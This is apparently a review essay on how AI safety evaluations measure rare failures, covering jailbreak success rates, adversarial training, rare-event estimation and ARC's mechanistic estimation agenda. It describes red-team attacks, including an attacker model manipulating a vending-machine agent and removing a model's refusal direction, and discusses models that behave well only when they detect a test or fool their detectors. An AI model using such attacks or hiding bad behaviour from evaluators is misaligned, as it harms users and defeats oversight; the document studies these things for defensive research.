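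The control also has to resemble the target. If the target detects the test and suppresses the behaviour while the control does not, the measured q₁ will be too high. GPT-Red's successes against older OpenAI models serve as a rough positive control, which makes its low success rate against GPT-5.6 more informative. But these models also differ from their target, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red itself, while the older models had been exposed to at most its weaker precursors. GPT-5.6 may therefore have become resistant to attackers in general, or mainly to GPT-Red.

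### When two attack success rates are comparable

Developers and researchers often cite attack success rates to show that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are valid only if the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and estimate them accurately.

They define the quantity using a threat model with three parts: the conditions of the attack, a criterion for success and a probability distribution over the attacker's goals. The definition therefore still depends on a distribution, but over goals rather than inputs. Attackers adapt their wording to the model, but their goals can stay the same, so evaluators can use the same distribution of goals to test two models.

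One published comparison did not meet the first condition. In it, one attack on Llama 2 13B succeeded on 89 percent of requests and another on 31 percent. The researchers had sampled 392 replies per request for the first attack and selected the most harmful-looking one, but took one reply per request for the second. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature. They got at least one successful reply to 83 percent of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88 percent on that model, though with a different judge.

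Errors by the judge can break the second condition even if everything else is identical. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a fraction t of real successes and wrongly counts a fraction f of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is on average

t · α + f · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models, where attacks on each actually succeed half the time and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The measured success rate for the first model is 46 percent, which implies that the judge catches 76 percent of successful attacks (t = 0.76) and wrongly counts 16 percent of failed ones as successes (f = 0.16). The measured rate for the second model is 60 percent, which implies t = 0.90 and f = 0.30. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. Such effects occur in practice. In one study,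 the success rate was 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64 and 36 percent with a ChatGPT judge, which reversed the order.

The goals chosen for an attack may also not violate the policy being tested. Another study reported success rates above 80 percent on ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that one clearly violated the ban, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed, so a model that answers those two is working properly.

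By these standards, the competition's seventeenfold gap between the best and worst models is a fair comparison only if similarly skilled people tried equally hard to attack each model and the judging was equally accurate for all of them.

### The distribution gap in adversarial training

Developers also use red-team findings for *adversarial training*, in which they train a model to resist attacks like those already found. The resulting models often refuse elaborate attacks but still comply with simple rewordings. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a gap between the training prompts and the far wider range of prompts that people could write. Existing methods search thoroughly for the worst small change to each training prompt, but they start from a small, fixed set of them.

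To define what the training should cover, let q(x, y) now be the probability that prompt x and response y occur together in natural language. The target distribution is

q̃(x, y) = q(x, y) / q(y is harmful)

for harmful responses y, and zero for all others. In other words, one takes all pairs of prompts and responses, discards those with a harmless response and scales up the rest until their probabilities add up to one. A prompt counts in proportion to how often it occurs with a harmful response.

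This target differs from attack traffic because q describes language in general, not what attackers send. It also differs from the best possible attack because it gives a bizarre string almost no weight, however well the string works. Hu and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that when training is limited, a developer should cover the most likely prompts first.

Nobody can sample from q̃ directly. The researchers used a diffusion language model, which generates text by modeling prompts and responses together, to produce varied prompts, and then applied the usual search for the worst small changes. They prove that the average loss on the generated prompts differs from that on the target by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε is the average total variation distance between generated and real prompts. This bound resembles the distance bound for testing and has the same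 weakness, because no one can measure ε for natural language.

The trained models were tested with 100 harmful requests and five attacks. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 100% |
| Best earlier method | 77% | 75% |
| New method | 36% | 18% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from one of the five attacks. On Llama, that attack succeeded on 77 percent of requests against the best earlier defense and 32 percent against the new one. None of the other four exceeded 4 percent against the earlier defense or 8 percent against the new one. The attack behind the improvement generates prompts with the same technique as the new training method. The results therefore show that training on a distribution protects well against attacks from that distribution, but they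 are much weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

Further experiments on Llama support the view that coverage matters. Raising the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the strongest attack's success rate from 54 to 22 percent. The choice of prompts also mattered. A model trained on the 16 prompts least likely to draw out the harmful response resisted 39 percent of attacks, while a model trained on one well-chosen prompt resisted 46 percent.

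The protection also made the models less compliant on a different distribution, XSTest, which consists of safe requests that sound dangerous. Llama's compliance fell from 66 to 46 percent and Qwen's from 75 to 46 percent. The best earlier method caused similar drops.

### What one reproduced failure proves

The difficulties with success rates do not affect red teaming's traditional use, showing that a failure exists. If a tester gets a harmful reply and can get it again, any worst-case claim that covers that input is false. Good average results on other inputs do not change this, just as a million harmless strings would not make "qzvkfwxjtb" safe. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of "existence proof" from their criticism.

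Kaur calculates how much a red-teaming result changes the odds that a model can produce a certain harmful output under some procedure. If a procedure has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a reproduced failure raises those odds about a hundredfold. A null result leaves them almost unchanged, because the procedure would probably have missed a rare failure anyway. Kaur warns against comparing the hundredfold increase with the modest evidence from a clean benchmark, because the two calculations concern different questions.

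An AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red three goals and a simulation of the agent to practise on. GPT-Red achieved all three goals. It got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. Months of ordinary sales might never have exposed these weaknesses.

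A successful attack also gives the developer the exact input that caused the failure, which a failure rate does not. After the developer fixes the problem, rerunning that input shows only that it no longer works. The developer needs a new campaign to find out whether other inputs still work. If that campaign finds nothing, the strength of the evidence for safety again depends on how often the campaign would have broken an unsafe model and how often it would have broken a safe one.

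## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A test can miss rare failures because it is too small, even when its prompts come from exactly the traffic the model will receive. A replay of a million messages would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a billion, but ChatGPT's users would encounter it two or three times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use.

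Researchers have tried to estimate the rate of rare failures from much smaller samples. They extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test, search for inputs that cause a failure and correct the estimate for the search, or sample replies from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model.

### The riskiest prompts in a test

A test that samples one reply per prompt gives only a pass or a fail for each prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, instead estimates each prompt's *elicitation probability*, q(x), which is the chance that prompt x produces a harmful reply.

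A few prompts can account for most of the risk. One prompt with a 10 percent chance of a harmful reply adds as many expected failures as a million prompts with a chance of one in 10 million each. The team therefore forecasts the highest elicitation probabilities. T(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. A deployment with 100,000 prompts will contain about one prompt above T(100,000), so the team uses this value as its forecast for the riskiest prompt. A test with 1,000 prompts is too small to measure T(100,000) directly.

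### A straight line in the tail

The team converts each elicitation probability q into a score, s = −log(−log q), using natural logarithms. The score rises with q. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. The team assumes the Gumbel type, for which the share of prompts above a score s falls exponentially once s is high. The logarithm of that share is then a straight line with a negative slope a:

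log(share of prompts above s) = a · s + b.

Let s(n) be the score that a share 1/n of prompts exceeds. Then log(1/n) = a · s(n) + b. Since log(1/n) is −log n, the solution is

s(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

The paper prints −(log n − b) / a, which has the wrong sign on b. Converting the correct score back into a probability gives

−log T(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a),

so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log T(n) by the same factor.

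Suppose that in a test, T(100) is 10⁻⁸ and T(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. A line through these two points has a = −3.32 and b = −14.28, though the actual method fits the line to the ten highest scores. The exponent halves from −8 to −4 when n grows tenfold, and on a straight line it halves again with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts, n | T(n) | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
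| 10,000 | 1% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | forecast |

For 100,000 prompts, the score is −(11.51 − 14.28) / (−3.32) = −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of 10 percent. The printed formula would give a score of 7.77 and a probability of 99.96 percent, and it would not reproduce the two measurements. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because forecasts that far off could not have matched the data as well as the reported ones did.

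In this example, a test with 1,000 prompts and one reply to each would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding a failure. If 100,000 deployment prompts follow the line exactly, the ten riskiest account for about three quarters of the expected failures.

### How good the forecasts were

The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The team computed how likely the tested models, all from 2024, were to reply with one specific harmful sentence. A single run of the model gives this probability, so the team didn't have to sample thousands of replies.

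When the team used the straight-line method to extrapolate from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were underestimates. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate the risk. That is the safer error, because underestimates give developers false confidence.

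The forecasts' average error was 1.67 orders of magnitude, or about 47-fold. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining 28 percent were off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, or about 2,500-fold. Larger tests reduced the average error, from 1.3 to 2.3 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000 prompts.

The probability of one exact sentence is also a poor measure of harm, since a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a key term. The average error was only about 1.5-fold. But these elicitation probabilities were high enough to measure by ordinary sampling, which left less room for large errors. The deployments also had at most 10,000 prompts.

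The study's longest extrapolations covered slightly less than a thousandfold increase in prompts, while going from 1,000 prompts to one day of ChatGPT traffic would be a 2.5-million-fold increase. The team argues that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but the trend could change anywhere beyond the data. In the ten-letter model, q(x) is zero for every string except "qzvkfwxjtb", so if a test misses this string, its ten highest scores are all zero. A trigger in one prompt out of 10 million could go undetected in the same way. The method can forecast a risk that rises smoothly from prompt to prompt, but not a separate failure that has no effect on the tested prompts' scores.

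### What model-written prompts represent

In these experiments, the test and deployment sets were random parts of the same collection, so the results show how well the method handles more prompts from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which trains agents so that their rare failures are easier to forecast, also splits its tasks at random into a small set for fitting and a large set that stands in for deployment.

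The misuse collection contains the prompts that one model writes from one template, excluding any that already include the key term. This reference distribution is clearly defined, but it is not a sample of what attackers send. It resembles what they would send if they all used the same model with the same instructions and never changed their approach after a refusal.

The study's results suggest that the choice of prompt writer and template matters. The team added a second template that required each prompt to include the dangerous question itself, because this requirement made harmful answers harder to get. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompts reached higher elicitation probabilities than the same number of prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku. A forecast based on Haiku's prompts would have been too low for attackers who used Sonnet.

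By the ratio bound, a difference in distribution can multiply the share of prompts above any given risk by at most the maximum ratio M, so the forecast for n deployment prompts is at most T(M · n). In the worked example, T(2,000) is about 0.06 percent, but if M is 50, the forecast for 2,000 deployment prompts is at most T(100,000), or 10 percent. The team suggests taking test prompts from past usage, which should work better for ordinary users than for attackers who adapt to the model.

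### Random inputs and a fixed rule for replies

In an earlier study, Wu and Hilton avoided the question of what the prompts represent by using input distributions defined completely by a formula. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Wu and Hilton drew the token at each position in an input at random, independently of the others. One of their eight distributions produced strings of hexadecimal digits, another common English words in random order, and a third capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed". They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top-ranked output.

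"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on very small models, with one, two or four layers, so that the researchers could check the estimates by brute force. For each model and input distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

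Two of their methods use *importance sampling*. This technique draws inputs from a different distribution R, under which failures are more common, and then corrects for the exaggeration. If D is the original distribution,

failure rate under D = average of [D(x)/R(x)] · f(x) over draws from R,

where f(x) is 1 if x causes the failure and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's idea of oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias works on the same principle.

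For the ten-letter model, let D be the uniform distribution and let R give the bad string a probability of 1 percent. A thousand draws from R will contain the bad string about ten times. Each occurrence counts as 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ of a failure, so the average over the thousand draws is 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is the correct rate. It is difficult to choose an R that favours the bad string before anyone knows what that string is. If R rarely produces failing inputs, the estimate will usually be zero.

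Wu and Hilton's first method searches for a good R by raising the probability of tokens that push the model towards the target. Their second method, adapted from an algorithm that finds jailbreaks, moves from input to input by changing one token at a time. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can supply R, as long as someone can calculate the ratio D(x)/R(x). This is one practical reason to use formal distributions, since the ratio depends on the exact probability of x under D, and nobody knows that probability for a real user's message.

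The paper's alternative, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's internal activity on random inputs and extrapolates to activity that would produce the target token, so it does not need to find a failing input. The better of two versions splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic records that produce the target token. It can be wrong because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other.

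The table gives the average loss for each method. A perfect estimate has a loss of zero, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation, better version | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
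| Importance sampling, step-by-step search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling scored best at every model size, but its score of 1.48 on the largest model is what a method would get if its estimates were consistently about 11 times too high.

The result also depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator who needs the estimate would not have those probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, and methods that use the model's internal activity did better.

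Of those methods, Wu and Hilton's activation method performed best when underestimates were penalized heavily, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. A new method from Parulekar and Liu generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, as a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six successive one-in-ten steps. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

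Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation even though importance sampling outperformed it, because a failing input may be impossible to find. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that code as zero. Treating the code as random immediately gives a good estimate, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

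There was also a safety reason for using formal distributions. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) account of its study, discusses models that behave well only when they detect a test. It proposes an input distribution that gives some probability to every input the model could receive in deployment. A sufficiently accurate estimate of the failure rate under this distribution could reveal bad behaviour that no test prompt triggers. ARC's later theoretical work pursues the same goal. The estimate would have to be extremely precise. For a uniform distribution over ten-letter strings, for example, the failure rate must be below 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ to rule out even one bad string.

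Wu and Hilton's work is a long way from this goal. Real prompts do not consist of independent tokens, and a developer worried about one specific output token could block it.

### A fixed prompt and random replies

Angell and colleagues estimate q(x) for one prompt at a time by importance sampling replies, using an unsafe copy of the model.

1. They record the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing.
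2. They partly remove this direction while the copy is running, which makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests.
3. They sample replies from the copy, and an automated judge marks the harmful ones.
4. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, and average over all the replies.

A copy that is too different from the original generates many harmful replies, but mostly ones the original would almost never generate. The estimate then depends on a few replies with very large weights. To prevent this, the team can blend the copy with the original model, or use the copy to generate the first few tokens and the original to generate the rest. The team chooses the settings using a tenth of the prompts.

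The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴, while 500 ordinary replies would have only a 5 percent chance of containing a failure at that rate. The method also worked for sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and for invented facts, though the team tested only 20 prompts for each.

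The paraphrases with the highest estimated risk were more likely to draw a harmful reply than the original requests. The researchers took 100 harmful requests, paired each with its highest-risk paraphrase, and sampled 100 ordinary replies to both versions. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11 percent of the original requests and to 61 percent of the paraphrases. For Phi-4, the figures were 5 and 31 percent.

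Much lower estimates are harder to trust. The study checked its estimates against reference values from 10,000 ordinary replies per prompt, and left out prompts for which none of these replies was harmful. One of its estimates for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible number of ordinary replies could confirm.

The judge's mistakes can also cause an error larger than the probability being estimated. A refusal is usually more likely from the original model than from the unsafe copy, so its weight is usually above 1. Wrongly marking one such refusal among 500 replies as harmful adds at least 0.002 to the estimate, 20 times a true probability of 10⁻⁴.

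The method requires access to the model's parameters, and tuning the unsafe copy requires examples of the failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) remove the need for examples in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training a copy towards the failure, guided by a signal that measures how close a reply is to it. They tested this approach on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For one kind of event, the appearance of certain tokens, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even with training included. They used two fairly small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2, and chose the events because their probabilities could be checked, which is much harder for harmful advice.

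In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model without using an unsafe copy. They regularly shift sampling effort to unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the failure.

### What each method holds fixed

| | Held fixed | Varies | Estimate | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* | Source of the prompts | Number of prompts | Highest q(x) among n prompts | Up to 100,000 prompts per question |
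| Wu and Hilton | Formula for the inputs, rule for choosing the output | Input | Share of inputs that give a certain output | 4.3 billion random inputs |
| Angell and colleagues | Prompt | Reply | q(x) for that prompt | 10,000 replies per prompt |

An evaluator could combine the first and last approaches. When q(x) is 10⁻⁴, ordinary sampling takes about 100,000 replies per prompt to produce ten failures, so 1,000 prompts would require 100 million. Sampling 500 replies per prompt from an unsafe copy reduces the total to 500,000. The evaluator could then use the straight-line method to extrapolate from these 1,000 prompts to more prompts from the same source.

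Angell and colleagues made their own forecast for new prompts, but they tested it under easy conditions. They split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random and used 30 percent to predict the risk in the other 70 percent. Each request had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of one they had already measured. Their formula also uses only the risks observed in the first group, so it assigns zero probability to a new prompt being riskier than the riskiest one measured.

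To get more realistic prompts, Wu and Hilton propose using a separate generative model to define the input distribution, and Angell and colleagues propose building a model of ordinary users. If a language model writes the prompts, researchers can compute the exact probability of each one from the model's parameters, so they can still use importance sampling. But the resulting failure rate would describe the simulated users rather than real ones.

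## Estimates that treat every input as equally likely

ARC, the organisation behind Wu and Hilton's study, hopes to estimate a model's failure rate by analysing its parameters instead of running it on sampled inputs. So far its mathematical results cover only simple input distributions, such as random bit strings, which are very different from what people send to a chatbot.

### A model, a detector and an attacker's distribution

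ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a training scheme with a model M, a *catastrophe detector* C and an input distribution D. The detector could be a group of AI models that examine each output at length. It labels catastrophic outputs 1 and all others 0, so the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D is the failure rate under D. One optimisation process adjusts D to raise this rate, while another trains M to lower it.

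Ordinary adversarial training needs an input on which the model fails. If nobody can find one, failing inputs can still have a tiny probability under D, and an accurate estimate of that probability would show which changes to the model reduce it. ARC's earlier post *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this idea to a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Such a model will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its failure rate in tests should be higher than a benign model's, even if both rates are too low to measure by sampling. The estimate only has to be accurate enough to tell the two models apart.

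The detector could be much slower than the model, so running it on every reply in deployment may not be practical. The scheme also fails if the model can fool the detector, a problem that ARC mostly leaves for separate work.

### From 10¹⁸ samples to three million

ARC illustrates the value of knowing a model's structure with a detector that outputs 1 only if three conditions hold at once. Each condition holds with a probability of one in a million under D. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, then

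failure rate = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Seeing one such failure would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Estimating each of the three probabilities separately takes about a million inputs, or three million in all.

Three million inputs is a bare minimum. With a million inputs per condition, there is only a 25 percent chance that every condition appears at least once, and the estimate is zero if any is missing. A hundred million inputs per condition would put the estimate within about 17 percent of the true value, and the total would still be more than three billion times smaller than 10¹⁸.

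Multiplying the three estimates relies on the conditions being independent. If the conditions always occurred together, the failure rate would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher, even though the three separate estimates would not change. ARC expects the structure of real models to be far too complex for people to understand, so it wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can use. These explanations may be as large as the model itself.

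### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for every type of model there is an algorithm that estimates a model's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in about the same computing time. The algorithm is given a short explanation of the particular model's structure.

To put this in symbols, let M_θ be the model and detector combined, θ their parameters, π the explanation and G the estimator. Averaging 1/ε² random samples gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. In roughly the time it takes to run those samples, G must achieve

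E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

Here x is the random input and c is a *context*, a second random string that determines the question. Without c, the explanation could simply contain the answer. Both are bit strings, and every string is equally likely.

ARC also requires G to be *mechanistic*, which it has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator derives its estimate from the model's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the model outputs 1 on all 100 n-bit inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because the structural analysis gives no reason to expect a 1 on any other input.

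An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. In a second version of the principle, another process builds the explanation while the model trains, using about as much compute as the training.

Matching sampling is a low standard for very rare failures. If a failure has probability p, the inequality allows a squared error of about p/N, where N = 1/ε² is the number of samples. Guessing zero gives a squared error of p², which meets this standard whenever p is below about 1/N. With p = 10⁻¹⁸ and a million samples, the typical error may be as large as 10⁻¹², a million times the true rate. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point about a combination lock that almost never opens. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every model to do far better than sampling on highly structured models, such as trained ones. The safety case depends on this expectation,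 which the inequality does not guarantee.

### The 2026 results

ARC's strongest result so far is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses random weights, as in a network before training. The inputs are Gaussian, so each number comes independently from the same bell curve. This makes every direction equally likely, and with 256 numbers per input, almost all inputs have about the same length, so the distribution is close to uniform on a sphere.

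The method estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. It starts with the known *cumulants* of the input distribution, which are statistics that include the mean, the variance and a series of corrections for departures from a bell curve. It then uses these to calculate approximate cumulants for each layer in turn, ending with the output.

The team proved that the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, given a fixed number of layers, a high enough target accuracy and certain functions between the layers. At a width of 256, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to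 run than sampling.

The advantage was largest for rare events. The team replaced the network's last function with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method had a typical error below 30 percent for probabilities of around one in 570,000. It still beat every alternative down to nearly one in 57 million. Sampling did worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,695.

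None of this yet applies to a trained model. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step is to update the explanation as training changes the network. This is likely to be much harder, because corrections the method omits can become important as a result of training. ARC has opened a public contest to improve on its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

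ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers other problems that, like random networks, have no trained parameters.

| Problem | Random inputs | Result against sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average output of a wide random network | Gaussian | Better |
| Chance that a random point is on the right side of many random planes | Gaussian | Roughly equal or better |
| Share of true/false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula | All assignments equally likely | Roughly equal or better |
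| Permanent (a relative of the determinant) of a random table of zeros and ones | All permutations equally likely | Worse |

These methods generally work when the functions and distributions have, in ARC's words, "sufficient symmetry, rather than being highly complex", and chatbot traffic doesn't have that symmetry.

### The missing D

In the original training scheme, an attacker optimises the input distribution D to make the model fail. Neither the matching sampling principle nor any of the solved cases includes that D, and the solved cases all use a simple distribution fixed in advance. As with the ten-letter model, a tiny failure rate under the fixed distribution is weak evidence of how the model would behave on inputs an attacker would choose.

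The principle also averages the error over random contexts, so an estimator can be completely wrong on a few of them, possibly the ones an attacker would pick. ARC accepts this limit because a context could encode any computer program, and ARC considers accuracy on every program "too much to ask for".

Equal weighting includes every input, and ARC suggests that a model with fewer failures on random inputs might also be safer in practice. But most of the failures counted in a uniform average may be ones no user would ever trigger. The weights would be irrelevant only if there were a proof that the model fails on no input in the set.

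### Equally likely what?

For text, the meaning of "every input is equally likely" depends on how one divides the text into units. Suppose a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, "helicopter" is one token and "qzvkfwxjtb" takes five. The table compares three ways of treating inputs equally. In the second, someone picks a length from one to five tokens at random and then picks each token at random. In the third, someone picks a meaning at random from a list of 100,000 and writes down the usual word for it.

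| What is equally likely | Probability of "helicopter" | Probability of "qzvkfwxjtb" |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-letter strings | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Meanings | 10⁻⁵ | 0 |

The last column gives the failure rates of a model that fails only on "qzvkfwxjtb". The rate is about ten billion times lower for tokens than for letters.

Choosing letters or tokens with equal probability produces almost nothing but gibberish. If 100 of the 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary would make sense at each point after the first, a random 20-token prompt makes sense throughout with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵². Giving every meaning equal weight produces sensible prompts, but nobody has a complete list of meanings, and the weights depend on how finely the list divides them. JailbreakBench similarly gives ten categories of misuse equal weight. Splitting one category into five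 would have raised that subject's share of the test from 10 to 36 percent.

### Building a generator into the model

ARC's partial answer to unrealistic inputs is to use a *generator*, a program that turns random bits into realistic inputs, as the first part of M_θ. To study how a classifier handles pictures of animals, for example, one would attach it to an image generator and feed random noise to the combined system.

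If g turns a random seed z into the input g(z), the average of C(M(g(z))) over equally likely seeds is exactly the failure rate under the distribution g produces. The generator can reintroduce D in the same way, because an attacker can optimise it. ARC intends the principle to hold for all parameters θ, so it would cover an optimised generator if someone can find the explanation.

The assumption about which inputs matter is then built into the generator. Suppose it takes 30-bit seeds (about 1.07 billion of them) and users send "qzvkfwxjtb" once in every 10 million prompts. A generator that matches real usage would produce that string from about 107 seeds. If only one seed produces it, even a perfect estimator will report a failure rate 107 times too low, and if no seed does, the estimator will report zero. Working out the right number of seeds requires looking at real traffic.

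A realistic generator is also a trained network, so the combined system is not among the cases ARC has solved. In the discussion below Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), one participant concluded that a formal input distribution "just passes the buck" to the generator, because at some point something has to learn from real data.

### Correlations that are not in the model

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. ARC recommends his three posts on the obstacles the plan faces. One obstacle is that correlations between input features are facts about the world, which an analysis of the model may not reveal.

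Suppose a model does harm when a prompt is angry, is about a named person and includes a home address, and each feature appears in one prompt in 10,000. If the features were independent, all three would appear together once in a trillion prompts. But angry messages about a particular person are probably more likely than other messages to include an address, and the model's parameters need not reflect that correlation. If a tenth of the angry prompts name a person, and a tenth of those include an address, all three features appear together once in a million prompts.

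ARC's earlier reply was that an estimate only needs to reflect the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. A model waiting for an opportunity to do harm must have some information about when that opportunity will come, and a good explanation of the model would include that information. This standard is reasonable for deliberate misconduct, but it does not help with accidental failures, because a model can fail on a combination of features without containing any information about how common that combination is.

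ARC's position became more definite in 2026. A researcher who had returned to the organisation replied below Matolcsi's post that everything in a purely computational system should have an explanation, and that only facts about an unknown input distribution have to come from data. One danger is that "the model behaves well" could enter the analysis as one of these facts. The researcher answered that the method should prefer simple facts. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", while a rule that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself.

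In June 2026, Mike Winer of ARC, writing in a personal capacity, proposed learning about the inputs from samples but analysing the model mechanistically. He argued that training may have shaped the model to fool its evaluators, a risk that natural data does not pose.

Suppose a model takes one number as input and fails if the number is above 4. The inputs follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. If the mean is actually 0, the true failure rate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Counting failures among 1,000 samples gives a typical error more than five times that rate. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, and then calculating how much of the curve is above 4, reduces the typical error to about 13 percent of the rate.

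The gain comes from knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. If one real input in 1,000 were a 5, the failure rate would be more than 30 times higher, and 37 percent of samples of 1,000 inputs would not contain a 5. Winer's argument is also weaker for attackers, because they choose inputs to make the model fail.

Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on real data. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, lists real data among the conditions for success and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

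### Triggers that no attacker can produce

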